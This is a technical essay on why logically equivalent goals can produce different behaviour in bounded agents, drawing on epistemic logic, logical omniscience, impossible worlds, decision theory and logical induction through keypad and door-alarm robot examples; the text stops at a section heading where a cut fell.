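# Why logically equivalent objectives can produce different behaviour in bounded AI systems

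## What it means for objectives to be equivalent and for an agent to be bounded

An objective is what an agent has to pursue, stated as an English sentence, a formula, or a reward function (a rule that gives each step of the agent's behaviour a numerical score). Designers of AI systems can nearly always write the same objective in several ways. Two statements of an objective are logically equivalent when logic alone guarantees that they are true in exactly the same circumstances. A perfect reasoner has no reason to act differently under equivalent wordings. But all real agents, including people, are bounded, meaning that they have limited time, memory, concepts, planning depth or training, and a bounded agent may act differently when the wording changes.

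Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, has an exact account of a perfect reasoner, which researchers have criticised for about sixty years. Decision theory assumes the same ideal less explicitly. Work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and on testing language models deals with agents that fall short of this ideal, but mostly cites neither field.

### Three pairs of goals

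A robot stands at a locked door with a keypad. One designer tells it to "enter 193707721". Another tells it to "enter the smaller prime factor of 2^67 − 1". Since 2^67 − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287, and both factors are prime, the two instructions require the same nine keystrokes. But a robot that can follow the first immediately may be unable to work out what to enter for the second.

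The safety rule for the door can be written as "if the alarm is on, the door is shut" or as "if the door is open, the alarm is off". These are contrapositives, and each forbids only the state in which the alarm is on and the door is open. But the robot could read the first as an order to shut the door when the alarm sounds, and the second as an order to silence the alarm when someone opens the door. If it is a fire alarm, it matters which of these the robot does.

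Adding a clause that is always true to a goal produces a logically equivalent goal. For example, "the parcel is on the shelf" is equivalent to "the parcel is on the shelf, and the lift is working or it is not". In symbols, p is equivalent to "p and (q or not q)". The added clause rules nothing out, but it mentions a lift, and an agent might have no concept of a lift, or might go and check on it.

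### Goals as sets of worlds

A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be. If the only facts of interest are whether the alarm is on and whether the door is shut, there are four possible worlds, and both versions of the safety rule are true in the same three. On the standard picture, the content of a sentence φ is the set of worlds where it is true, written [φ], and the content of a goal is the set of worlds that satisfy it. Two goals φ and ψ are equivalent when [φ] = [ψ], so equivalent goals have the same content.

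The possible-worlds picture comes largely from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* applied it to epistemic logic. In a 1969 statement given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, he says that ascribing any propositional attitude to someone divides the possible worlds into those in accordance with the attitude and those incompatible with it. Wanting something to be so is a propositional attitude, so the picture also applies to goals. Hintikka limited the division to worlds that "we can distinguish in the part of language we use" when we make the ascription. This language is the observer's, and the agent may draw different distinctions. Many of the problems between designers and bounded agents start from that mismatch.

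Critics have long called the picture too coarse because it leaves out distinctions between contents that coincide in every possible world. Bjerring and Skipper, in *Hyperintensionality and Topicality*, use the standard term for these, "hyperintensional distinctions". In each of the three pairs above, the two wordings can count as different goals only if we draw distinctions of this kind.

### Four grades of equivalence

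"Equivalent" covers several relations of different strength, and people slide between them. The keypad can illustrate all four, starting each time from "enter 193707721".

| Grade | What guarantees the match | A partner for "enter 193707721" |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Logic alone | "Enter 193707721, and the lift is working or it is not" |
| Mathematical | Logic and the truths of mathematics | "Enter the smaller prime factor of 2^67 − 1" |
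| Environmental | The above and the facts of one environment | "Enter the number on the sticker by the keypad", where the sticker reads 193707721 |
| Same optimal policies | No way of acting is best for one and not for the other | Ten points for the right code, where the original reward was one point |

Possible-worlds analysis does not distinguish logical from mathematical equivalence. The factors of 2^67 − 1 are the same in every possible world, so the factoring instruction and the plain one are satisfied in exactly the same worlds. Many writers therefore treat the two kinds of equivalence as one. The distinction matters when the agent is bounded, because a four-line truth table is enough to establish the equivalence in the door example, while the keypad example has no comparably simple check.

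*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) treats environmental equivalence precisely. It models options as small programs of the form "if t then a else b", where t is a statement about the world. Two programs are equivalent, relative to a collection of interpretations, if every interpretation in the collection turns them into the same function from states to outcomes. When the collection contains all the interpretations that respect the ordinary meaning of "and" and "not", this is logical equivalence, and "if t then a else b" is equivalent to "if not-not-t then a else b". Adding a theory, a set of statements that the decision maker takes to hold in every state, rules out some interpretations, so more programs become equivalent. For example, "buy bonds if the rate in period two is 4%" and "buy bonds if the rate in period three is 4%" are the same option if the theory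 includes the statement that interest rates will not change between those periods, but different options without that statement.

The theory here is the decision maker's, and it may contain less than the modeller's. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a 1982 experiment by McNeil and others on lung cancer treatment. One group read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 are alive after five years. The figures for radiation were 100, 77 and 22. Another group read the same results as deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Radiation was preferred by 18% of those who read the survival figures and 44% of those who read the mortality figures. Blume and colleagues suggest that some people's working theory did not contain the link between "90 live" and "10 die".

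The door example also needs a link of this sort, because its two rules are logically equivalent only if "open" means "not shut" and "off" means "not on". A robot might have four separate detectors, for open, shut, on and off, and no rule connecting them. It would then have sixteen possible combinations of readings instead of four, and the two rules would forbid different ones. The designer treats the missing connections as part of logic, but the robot would need to be given them as knowledge about the world.

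Under the weakest grade of equivalence, two objectives have the same optimal policies. A policy is a rule for acting, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other policy does better. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the optimal policies unchanged, although the two reward functions assign different values to each success. Logical equivalence is the strongest grade. Logically equivalent goals are mathematically equivalent, and mathematically equivalent goals match in every environment. If the reward is one point for satisfying the goal and nothing otherwise, goals that match throughout an environment yield the same rewards there and so have the same optimal policies. None of these implications holds in reverse.

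Goals that agree only on the training data do not belong in the chain. Suppose a developer trains the robot at forty doors, which all happen to have the code 193707721 and a sticker showing it. "Enter 193707721" and "enter the number on the sticker" earn the same reward at every door. At a forty-first door with a different code, even a perfect reasoner could satisfy only one of them. They are therefore different goals, and training did not determine which one the robot has.

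This case is close to environmental equivalence, and in a company that owns only those forty doors the same two goals are environmentally equivalent. Environmental equivalence requires the goals to agree in every state the environment can reach, whereas here they agree only in the states the agent happened to meet. A claim of environmental equivalence is therefore only as reliable as the description of the environment it is based on. If a robot goes wrong at the forty-first door, that is not evidence of sensitivity to wording, because an unbounded agent pursuing the wrong one of the two goals would have gone wrong there too.

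### What a perfect reasoner knows

The standard semantics of knowledge applies the division of worlds to what an agent's information leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains it with a woman called Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in the yard but cannot see the yard, and a dog that never barks. Her information leaves two worlds open, hen with dog and hen without. There is a hen in both, so she knows there is a hen. There is a dog in only one, so she does not know whether there is a dog. In general, with Kφ for "the agent knows that φ":

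Kφ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world that the agent considers possible at w.

Logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows, follows in a few lines.

1. At w, the agent knows φ. (Assumption.)
2. So φ is true at every world the agent considers possible at w. (From 1, by the definition.)
3. φ logically implies ψ, so ψ is true at every possible world where φ is true. (Assumption.)
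4. Every world the agent considers possible is a possible world. (Part of the model.)
5. So ψ is true at every world the agent considers possible at w. (From 2, 3 and 4.)
6. So at w, the agent knows ψ. (From 5, by the definition.)

The agent knows ψ as soon as it knows φ, without inferring ψ from φ, however long the proof that connects them. It also knows every tautology, because a tautology is true at all possible worlds and so at all those the agent considers possible.

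The same conclusion follows, without mentioning worlds, from two principles that look harmless. The first is that the agent knows every theorem. The second is that an agent who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. Suppose "φ implies ψ" is a theorem. The agent knows it by the first principle, so if the agent also knows φ, it knows ψ by the second. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) shows that both principles hold in the standard structures, so anyone who adopts those structures must accept both.

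Closure under equivalence is the principle that anyone who believes, wants or intends something has the same attitude to everything logically equivalent to it. For knowledge, the principle follows from the six-line argument, applied once in each direction when φ and ψ imply each other. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago 2006) lists it as one of seven closure conditions classed as omniscience. The strongest is closure under entailment, which implies the other six.

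For goals, the strongest condition is wrong. Someone who wants the door shut need not want it to be true that either the door is shut or the building is on fire, although the first entails the second. We can avoid this condition by dropping the definition of knowledge above and listing, for each agent, the sets of worlds it wants to be in. (Logicians call models of this kind neighbourhood models.) The list can include [φ] and leave out the larger sets that contain it, so an agent can want something without wanting everything it entails. Closure under equivalence remains, because if φ and ψ are equivalent, [φ] and [ψ] are the same set, and the list cannot include one and leave out the other. No change to the logic of wanting will remove this closure as long as we treat contents as sets of possible worlds.

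According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka warned in the 1962 book that introduced the semantics against inferring "he knows that q" from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p. The person "may fail to see that p entails q", especially when the two sentences are complicated. Hintikka's first response was to keep the rules but reinterpret them as describing which positions are defensible. If someone claims to know p, and we can show by an argument they would accept that q follows, then it would be irrational for them to keep saying that they do not know whether q. Hintikka calls such a position indefensible.

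Jago argues that this fails. If the argument has to be one that the person would accept, defensibility no longer matches entailment, because the sentences may be too long for anyone to parse or the person may reject classical logic on principle. If any proof will do, accepted or not, then "indefensible" means only that a proof exists. Nobody doubted that, and it doesn't explain why the proof should bear on what somebody knows. The objection seems right, and it also applies to goals, though this is an inference, since the dispute was about knowledge. We may fairly criticise a robot that has the factoring instruction and does not type 193707721, but the criticism doesn't help us predict what the robot will type.

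In 1975 Hintikka put the problem more sharply, as four claims that cannot all be true. Jago sets them out roughly like this:

- An agent knows φ if and only if φ is true at every world compatible with what the agent knows.
- Some agents know a thing without knowing everything that it logically implies.
- A sentence is logically true if and only if it is true at every possible world.
- Every world compatible with what an agent knows is logically possible.

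Jago argues that agents do miss consequences, because mathematicians surely learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This answers a defender of omniscience who might deny it on the ground that a valid argument's premises already contain its conclusion. Rather than deny that agents miss consequences, Hintikka gave up the last claim, line 4 of the derivation, and allowed agents to leave open worlds that are in fact impossible. *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka 1989, a reprint of the 1975 paper) notes that the charge of omniscience applies "analogously for all the other propositional attitudes", so it also applies to a theory of goals.

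### Why an ideal maximiser ignores the wording

Decision theory arrives at closure under equivalence by a shorter road. An expected-utility maximiser gives each world w a utility U(w), works out how probable each world is if it performs action a, and picks the action with the highest average:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w), summed over all possible worlds w.

To give this agent the goal φ, we set U(w) to 1 if w is in [φ] and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of an action, EU(a), is then the probability that the action brings φ about. If we give the agent the goal ψ instead, where [φ] = [ψ], U(w) stays the same at every world, so EU(a) stays the same for every action and the ranking of actions doesn't change. The same argument holds for richer utility functions as long as utility depends only on which world comes about, so it doesn't cover an agent that cares about how its instructions are worded.

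Equivalent wordings can lead an ideal maximiser to act differently only when two actions tie for best, since either is then a correct choice. Suppose the alarm is on, the door is open, and the robot cares only about the safety rule. Shutting the door and silencing the alarm both restore the rule. If they are equally likely to succeed, a flawless maximiser could do one under the first wording and the other under the second without losing any utility. If its utility function also includes something that favours one action, such as whether the people upstairs hear the alarm, the tie breaks and the wording no longer matters. Different behaviour at the door therefore does not by itself show that an agent reasons badly, as the designer may have left the goal incomplete.

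In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), the economist Barton Lipman imagines offering someone either $100 or a box. According to a rule on a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. Assume that the digit is not 1. The usual theory predicts that a rational person takes the box, since everything needed to work out its contents is on the blackboard. The theory treats an option as a function from states of the world to payoffs, and it allows only consistent states. √2 has the same digits in every consistent state, so the box is the same function as a certain $200. The model therefore cannot represent someone who hesitates, as almost anybody would.

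The standard theory treats information the same way it treats options. An agent learns something by ruling out states, and logically equivalent pieces of information rule out the same states. Lipman uses the term "framing effect" for cases where two logically equivalent pieces of information lead to different choices, but sets aside cases where the agent knows they are equivalent and responds differently anyway. Those cases need a different explanation, because better reasoning would eliminate the effect only when the agent had not recognized the equivalence.

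Leonard Savage, who gave expected-utility theory its classic axioms, was uneasy about how much computation it can require. The philosopher Ian Hacking opens a discussion with Savage's example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person must compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could include the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that trying to include it would lead to paradox.

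### Ways of being bounded

If logically equivalent goals lead a real agent to behave differently, some assumption of the idealisation doesn't hold for that agent, and it matters which one. At least five kinds of limit can cause the difference.

- Computation. The agent understands every word of the goal and lacks the time or memory to work out what it comes to. Halpern and Pucella mention adversaries in computer security who cannot factor a large composite number, and players of a game whose equilibrium is hard to compute. The keypad separates agents here.
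- Concepts. The agent has no idea of something the goal mentions. An agent without the concept of a lift may fail to adopt the version of the parcel goal with the idle clause.
- Attention. The agent has all the concepts, and may even know that the wordings are equivalent, but each wording brings a different part of the situation forward. "If the alarm is on" starts the robot thinking about the door.
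- Planning depth. The agent looks only a few steps ahead. Two reward functions with the same optimal policies can score those few steps differently.
- Training. The agent learned its responses from examples, and the examples contained one wording far more often than the other.

Defining what a bounded agent can and cannot do is harder than it looks. *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Thomason, 2016) considers an algorithm that factors a number by picking two primes at random. In one sense it "can" factor anything in a single step, just as anyone can log into a stranger's email account by typing the right password by chance. In the same sense, the robot at the keypad can press the nine keys in the right order, but it has no reliable way to work out from its instruction which keys to press. Thomason doubts that anyone has a good general theory of how hard it is to get from an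 instruction to the right action. He thinks mathematical examples show that possible worlds alone cannot supply such a theory, though he would keep the framework until there is a better one.

The limits also overlap, so an example does not always test what it seems to test. An ordinary laptop with a factoring program can factor 2^67 − 1 in well under a second, so the keypad is hard only for an agent that has to answer without such a program or within a very small budget of steps. The factorisation might also have appeared in a language model's training text. The model could then produce the nine digits from memory, and its success would be little evidence of its ability to compute them.

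## Equivalent goals that take different amounts of computation

In the simplest case, equivalent goals produce different behaviour because one takes more computation, and an agent pursuing it runs out of time or memory before it can act.

### The keypad on a budget

Suppose the robot at the keypad has no factoring program and has never seen the answer. Told to enter the smaller prime factor of 2^67 − 1, it divides that number by each odd number from 3 upwards until a division leaves no remainder. That happens at 193,707,721, the 96,853,860th number it tries. If the robot is limited to one million divisions, it stops about 1% of the way there with nothing to type. If the limit is a hundred million, it finds the code and presses the same nine keys as it would under the plain instruction.

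What the robot can do with its budget also depends on what it knows. Every prime factor of 2^67 − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134 (twice 67) and leaves a remainder of 1 or 7 when divided by 8. A robot that knows this can skip most of the candidate factors.

| Numbers the robot tries | Divisions of 2^67 − 1 | Budget of 1 million | Budget of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every odd number from 3 | 96,853,860 | Fails | Succeeds |
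| Only numbers one more than a multiple of 134 | 1,445,580 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Only those that also leave 1 or 7 on division by 8 | 722,790 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

How hard a goal is for an agent depends on the procedure the agent uses. The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole, who announced the factors of 2^67 − 1 in 1903, reportedly said that finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays".

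Checking the answer takes less computation than finding it. If someone shows the robot both instructions, it can confirm that they match by dividing once by 193,707,721 and then testing that this number and the quotient are both prime. Trial division by odd numbers does this in about 443,000 divisions in all. A robot with a budget of one million divisions could therefore verify that the two goals are equivalent, even though it could not get from the second goal to the code by trial division.

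### How hard it is to recognise equivalence

An agent could also replace a hard goal with an easy one if it noticed that the two were equivalent. How hard it is to notice the equivalence depends on the language in which the goals are written.

Propositional logic combines simple statements using "and", "or", "not" and "if". Two formulas are equivalent if they have the same truth value in every row of a truth table. A table for n simple statements has 2^n rows, so the door rules need four rows, while rules that mention forty facts need more than a trillion. A single row where two formulas differ proves that they are not equivalent, and checking that row is quick. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs like this make up the class coNP. Checking equivalence is coNP-complete, meaning that every problem in coNP translates efficiently into it, so no method is fast in all cases unless P =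 NP.

Halpern and Pucella mention the same classification for validity, the question of whether a formula is true in every row. Validity and equivalence problems can each be restated as the other, because φ and ψ are equivalent exactly when "φ if and only if ψ" is valid, and φ is valid exactly when it is equivalent to "q or not q". So spotting an idle clause, like the one about the lift, is in general as hard as spotting any other equivalence.

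Designers often use linear temporal logic to write goals that unfold over time. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to propositional logic, so a goal can be "whenever the alarm sounds, the door is eventually shut". These formulas are true or false of whole sequences of states, so a truth table is not enough to check whether two of them are equivalent. This problem is PSPACE-complete. An agent can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formulas, but all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

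First-order logic adds "every" and "some", which makes equivalence undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every pair of formulas. A program can search through all possible proofs, and if the formulas are equivalent, it will eventually find a proof that they are. If they aren't, the search may never end, and there is no general way to compute when it is safe to stop.

These results all concern the worst case as formulas get longer, so we can infer little from them about any particular pair. Programs that solve propositional problems routinely handle formulas with many thousands of variables.

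### Canonical forms

One remedy is to convert every goal into a canonical form, so that equivalent goals have the same form. An agent that did this and then discarded the original wording could not respond differently to equivalent goals. A truth table with its rows in a fixed order is a canonical form, but it has 2^n rows for a goal with n variables.

The computer scientist Randal Bryant introduced a more compact one in 1986, the reduced ordered binary decision diagram. It is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "true" or "false". "Ordered" means the questions come in the same order along every path. "Reduced" means identical parts have been merged and questions that don't affect the result have been removed. Bryant proved that, for a fixed question order, equivalent formulas always have the same diagram.

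Take the rule "if the alarm is on, the door is shut", and ask about the alarm first. The full chart has three questions:

1. Is the alarm on? If no, go to 2. If yes, go to 3.
2. Is the door shut? If yes, true. If no, also true.
3. Is the door shut? If yes, true. If no, false.

The answer to question 2 makes no difference, so we delete it and send "no" at question 1 straight to "true". Questions 1 and 3 remain. Starting from "if the door is open, the alarm is off" gives the same two questions, since that rule also holds automatically when the alarm is off and requires a shut door when it is on. The lift disappears from the parcel goal in the same way. (Researchers have also used these diagrams in training language models.)

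The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the questions. Suppose the door rule applies to n rooms, each with its own alarm and door. If we go room by room, the diagram needs only two questions per room, or 2n in total, because a robot working through it can forget each room after checking it. If all the alarm questions come first, then when the robot gets to the doors it must still remember which alarms were on, because each combination requires a different set of doors to be shut. The diagram then needs 2^(n+1) − 2 questions. For three rooms the totals are 6 and 14, and for twenty rooms they are 40 and 2,097,150.

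Finding the best variable order is NP-hard, and sometimes every order produces a very large diagram. Bryant showed that when multiplying binary numbers, at least one digit of the product needs an exponentially large diagram whatever the order. Such cases are to be expected, because comparing two finished diagrams is quick. If building them were always quick too, we could quickly check whether any two formulas are equivalent, which is a coNP-complete problem. Canonical forms therefore make an agent consistent only when it has enough computing power and time to build them.

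### Knowing what a procedure can answer

Algorithmic knowledge replaces the standard definition of knowledge with one that depends on what the agent can compute. In the version Halpern and Pucella describe, the agent has a procedure A that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and

Kφ is true if and only if A(φ) = "Yes".

A need not give equivalent sentences the same answer. Suppose a robot searches for factors upwards from 3 and can do at most one million divisions. If it is asked whether 193707721 is the smaller prime factor of 2^67 − 1, it returns "?" because it runs out of divisions before reaching that number.

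Halpern and Pucella call a procedure sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true at every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only for sentences that are false at one or more of those worlds. A sound procedure can't return "Yes" for φ and "No" for an equivalent sentence ψ, because the "Yes" means that φ, and therefore ψ, is true at all those worlds. Its answers for φ and ψ can differ only if one answer is "?". This suggests that if a robot acts on a sound procedure's answers, a shortage of computation will make it stall under one wording rather than do the opposite of what it does under the other.

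*An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (Soysal, 2023) points out that the definition sets no time limit, so an agent whose procedure would return "Yes" after a century still counts as knowing. The logician Ho Ngoc Duc added a time limit, so that an agent knows φ "within n units" if it can reliably derive the answer "yes" in that time. "Reliably" excludes lucky guesses, such as the random factoring that worried Thomason. Under this definition, the robot that tries every odd number knows the code within a hundred million divisions but not within one million.

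Soysal sets the limit at a few seconds, depending on context, because belief should be available to guide action. Her example is Ola, who knows that her school has 6,299 students. Ola can order the right amount of school gear, but doesn't know what to say when someone asks whether the number of students is prime. She would not know how to follow the instruction "order one scarf per student if the number of students is prime", although it requires the same order as "order 6,299 scarves".

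### When thinking has a price

An agent's computation may count against its payoff instead of having a fixed limit. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a one-player game in which the player receives a random odd n-bit number and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. Game theory usually doesn't count computation against the payoff, so the best choice is to work out the answer, however long the number is. Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline once the number is long enough, because a right answer pays only $1 more than declining, which is too little to justify the computation.

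In their framework, a player chooses a program instead of a move. The payoff depends on the program's output and on its complexity for the given input, which can represent running time or memory. Suppose the number is composite. The instructions "say correctly whether this number is prime" and "say 'composite'" then require the same answer. A player with the second instruction collects $2 at once, while a player with the first may do best to decline. Their different behaviour doesn't mean that either has made a mistake, since both have maximised their payoff with complexity taken into account.

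About one in 1,040 odd numbers of 3,000 bits is prime, so a player in the game who always says "composite" without examining the number earns about $1.04 on average, slightly more than by declining. When testing a number takes a lot of computation, the best policy that takes little may be to ignore the number, even though this gives the wrong answer for every prime.

Halpern and Pass do not count the computation players need to work out which program to use. They assume that players have enough experience to know. That is reasonable for a familiar game, but it leaves Savage's problem of how to account for the effort of thinking partly unsolved, because deciding how to think also takes effort.

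### Judging programs instead of acts

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, leave that decision to the designer. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better, on average, in the environments it will face. They apply this standard to whole programs rather than individual acts because there may be acts that no program can find in time. They call a function computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible if a program can give that output when it is needed. For example, a chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find excellent moves, but it would run out of time first.

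They prove that when the deadline is fixed and the designer can choose from procedures with known running times and average quality, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. A deadline of one million divisions rules out the first two procedures in the keypad table, so a robot that lacked the third would do better to call for help than to start dividing.

Bounded optimality alone does not make the wording of a goal matter. Russell and Subramanian score a program by the history of states it brings about. Equivalent goals give every history the same score, so they have the same bounded-optimal programs. If the designer knows that the robot will only face this one door, the best program for either goal presses 193707721 without doing any arithmetic. Halpern and Pass similarly observe that, in their game, the best program for any particular number just prints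 the right answer.

One can infer from the definitions that equivalent goals differ in how much computation they require only when the agent receives the goal as an input. A robot that must handle many instructions its designer has not seen can't have all the answers built in. It has to work them out after reading each instruction, and some wordings require more computation than others.

### Credences in equivalent sentences

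So far the agent has either had an answer or lacked one, but it could also have a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Ordinary probability theory gives equivalent sentences equal probability, so it can't represent an agent that is unsure whether two sentences are equivalent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for handling this uncertainty that a computable reasoner can meet.

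Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as market prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's credence in φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. A slow process of deduction keeps adding theorems to a list. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that uses a polynomial-time strategy can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists.

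One example trader in "Logical Induction" compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 55 cents. The gap is 15 cents, so the trader buys 0.15 of a share in φ, sells 0.15 of a share in "not not φ", and makes 2.25 cents. The two shares always pay the same, so the trader can't lose this money later. If a gap of that size kept recurring, the profits would grow without limit, so in a logical inductor the gap must shrink towards zero. When an equivalence needs a proof, a trader can wait for the proof to appear.

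In the limit, then, sentences that the background theory proves equivalent have equal credence. There is also a stronger guarantee. Suppose a fast program lists pairs of sentences (φ_1, ψ_1), (φ_2, ψ_2) and so on, and the theory proves each pair equivalent. Garrabrant and colleagues have a theorem about linear relations between truth values, and applying it to φ_n − ψ_n gives

P_n(φ_n) − P_n(ψ_n) → 0 as n grows.

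The credences converge by day n, even if the proof for the nth pair would take far longer than n days. But the program has to write out both members of each pair. For a list of keypads, the reasoner therefore learns to match each code with its factoring description when it sees both. This doesn't show that it can find a code from the description alone.

None of this guarantees anything about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if we set all its credences on day 23 to zero. We could likewise give two equivalent sentences credences of 0.9 and 0.1 on that day. No program can compute, for every theorem, a day after which its credence stays close to 1. Such a program would let us decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for a first-order theory strong enough to describe computation. An expected-utility maximiser acting on today's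 credences could therefore rank its actions differently under two equivalent goals.

The algorithm is also too inefficient to use, and it doesn't choose what to think about. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that the algorithm's beliefs about "counterpossibilities", or what would follow if a logical falsehood were true, may not be good. A robot deciding what to type may need such beliefs, because it has to consider what would happen if some other number were the smaller factor.

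### Which examples computation separates

Of the three pairs of goals, only the keypad pair could lead to different behaviour because of the amount of computation required, and only in an agent whose procedure does not finish within its computing limit. The other two pairs are quick to check, though they could take much more computation if the door rules covered hundreds of rooms or if the idle clause about the lift were a long and obscure tautology. A robot that can follow either goal in one of these two pairs as written almost certainly has enough computing power to check that they are equivalent, so if it treats them differently we need another explanation.

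## Impossible worlds: agents that do not see that two descriptions are equivalent

A robot may have enough computing power to compare its two door rules but never compare them, and so may know one without knowing the other. Standard epistemic logic cannot describe this robot, because the two rules are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Hintikka's 1975 remedy can describe it by letting agents treat some impossible worlds as possible. Economists later used the same idea to model choice.

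We call "if the alarm is on, the door is shut" the shut rule, and "if the door is open, the alarm is off" the silence rule.

### A robot that knows only one of the rules

Suppose the alarm is in fact off, the door is shut, and the robot leaves two worlds open.

| Sentence | Actual world | Impossible world |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm is on | False | True |
| The door is shut | True | False |
| Shut rule | True | True |
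| Silence rule | True | False |

In the actual world, the facts about the alarm and the door determine whether each rule is true. In the impossible world, nothing has to follow from anything else, so we can fill in its column as we like. The entry for the shut rule breaks the laws of logic, because that rule should be false when the alarm is on and the door is open.

The definition of knowledge stays the same. The robot knows the shut rule because it is true at both worlds the robot considers possible, but it doesn't know the silence rule, which is false at one of them. In ordinary terms, the robot accepts the shut rule but hasn't noticed that this rule excludes an open door while the alarm is sounding.

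The laws of logic don't change either. *Realizing impossibilities* (Mai, 2023) defines a formula as valid if it is true at every possible world of every model, regardless of whether it is true at impossible worlds. "The shut rule holds if and only if the silence rule holds" is therefore still valid, although the robot doesn't know it.

Logicians have built impossible worlds in several ways. Veikko Rantala's "urn models", which Hintikka used in 1975, treat "every" and "some" as draws from an urn whose contents may change between draws, so anyone who makes only a few draws can miss a contradiction. In Rantala's later work, an impossible world can be any assignment of truth values to sentences, as in the table. Mai calls these open worlds. Other logicians make impossible worlds obey a weaker logic, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. Mai objects that the agent then reasons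 perfectly in the weaker logic.

The objection matters for our examples. If we read "if p then q" as "not p, or q", the two door rules are still equivalent in the weaker logic. But the two parcel goals are not, because "the lift is working or it is not" isn't true at a world where "the lift is working" has no truth value. The choice of logic for the impossible worlds therefore determines which equivalent goals the agent can treat differently.

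Extending this from knowledge to goals is an inference. Let the content of a goal be the set of all worlds, possible or impossible, where the goal is satisfied. The content of the shut rule then includes both worlds, while that of the silence rule includes only the actual one, so closure under equivalence no longer holds. Suppose the robot gives the actual world a probability of 0.8 and the impossible one 0.2, and earns one point if its rule is satisfied. Going to the door loses it 0.1 points but guarantees that its rule is satisfied, whichever rule it has. If its goal is the shut rule, it expects 1 point for staying and 0.9 for going, so it stays. If its goal is the silence rule, it expects 0.8 for staying and 0.9 for going, so it goes.

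### Deriving impossible states from behaviour

We could add every conceivable inconsistent state to the usual list and apply expected-utility theory as before. Lipman gives three reasons not to.

One problem with impossible worlds is that they greatly increase the number of options, because standard theory requires the agent to rank every function from states to payoffs. Suppose someone can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 and thinks each could be anything from 0 to 9. Lipman counts at least 100,000 states, although logic allows only one. An option that was a single sum of money becomes a list of at least 100,000 sums, and it would be odd to model a limited reasoner by giving it so much more to compare.

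Another reason is that some of the added states are hard to justify. If someone who understands multiplication doesn't realise that a box containing 200 × 1 dollars contains $200, the model must include a state where 200 × 1 is not 200.

Lipman's third reason, perhaps the most important, is that the theory requires the agent to have sensible preferences after receiving any possible information, which would now include contradictions. For example, an agent choosing among three envelopes might learn that the first holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first. It is hard to say what a sensible preference among them would be.

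Lipman instead starts from the agent's behaviour and adds only the impossible states needed to explain it. The construction goes like this:

1. Take a set of pieces of information. They are bare points, and nothing in the model marks one of them as the negation of another.
2. Specify which sets of these points are consistent. Any part of a consistent set must also be consistent.
3. Define a true state as a maximal consistent set, meaning one that becomes inconsistent if we add anything to it.
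4. Count two pieces of information as logically equivalent if exactly the same true states contain them.
5. Record how the agent ranks its options after receiving each consistent set of information.
6. If the agent ranks its options differently after two equivalent pieces of information, add impossible states that contain one piece and not the other.

The door example has three pieces of information: the shut rule, the silence rule, and the report that the alarm is on and the door is open. The two rules are consistent with each other, but each is inconsistent with the report. There are therefore two true states, one containing both rules and one containing only the report. The rules are logically equivalent because they belong to the same true state.

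Now suppose the robot acts the same way after learning the silence rule as after learning both rules, but differently after learning only the shut rule. We can explain this by adding an impossible state that contains the shut rule and the report, like the impossible world in the table. But a state that contains only the shut rule would explain the behaviour equally well. Lipman acknowledges that the added states are not unique.

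Without added states, this robot could not be an expected-utility maximiser, since equivalent pieces of information rule out the same true states.

The construction does not work for every agent. Lipman calls a set of information A more informative than a set B, for a given agent, if adding B to A does not change what the agent does. The construction requires this relation to be transitive, but it may not be for an agent with a fixed budget. Suppose a robot can take one step of inference per instruction, so that it can infer B from A and C from B, but not C from A. Then A is more informative than B, and B than C, but A is not more informative than C. Lipman points out that the model therefore excludes agents with a fixed amount of time for computation. This is a serious limitation, because the robot with a limited number of divisions is such an agent.

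Lipman also considers an agent that always recognises what a single piece of information implies, and makes mistakes only when combining several pieces. This agent would treat the two door rules alike, since each implies the other, but it could still miss a consequence of three or four rules taken together.

### Pricing the box

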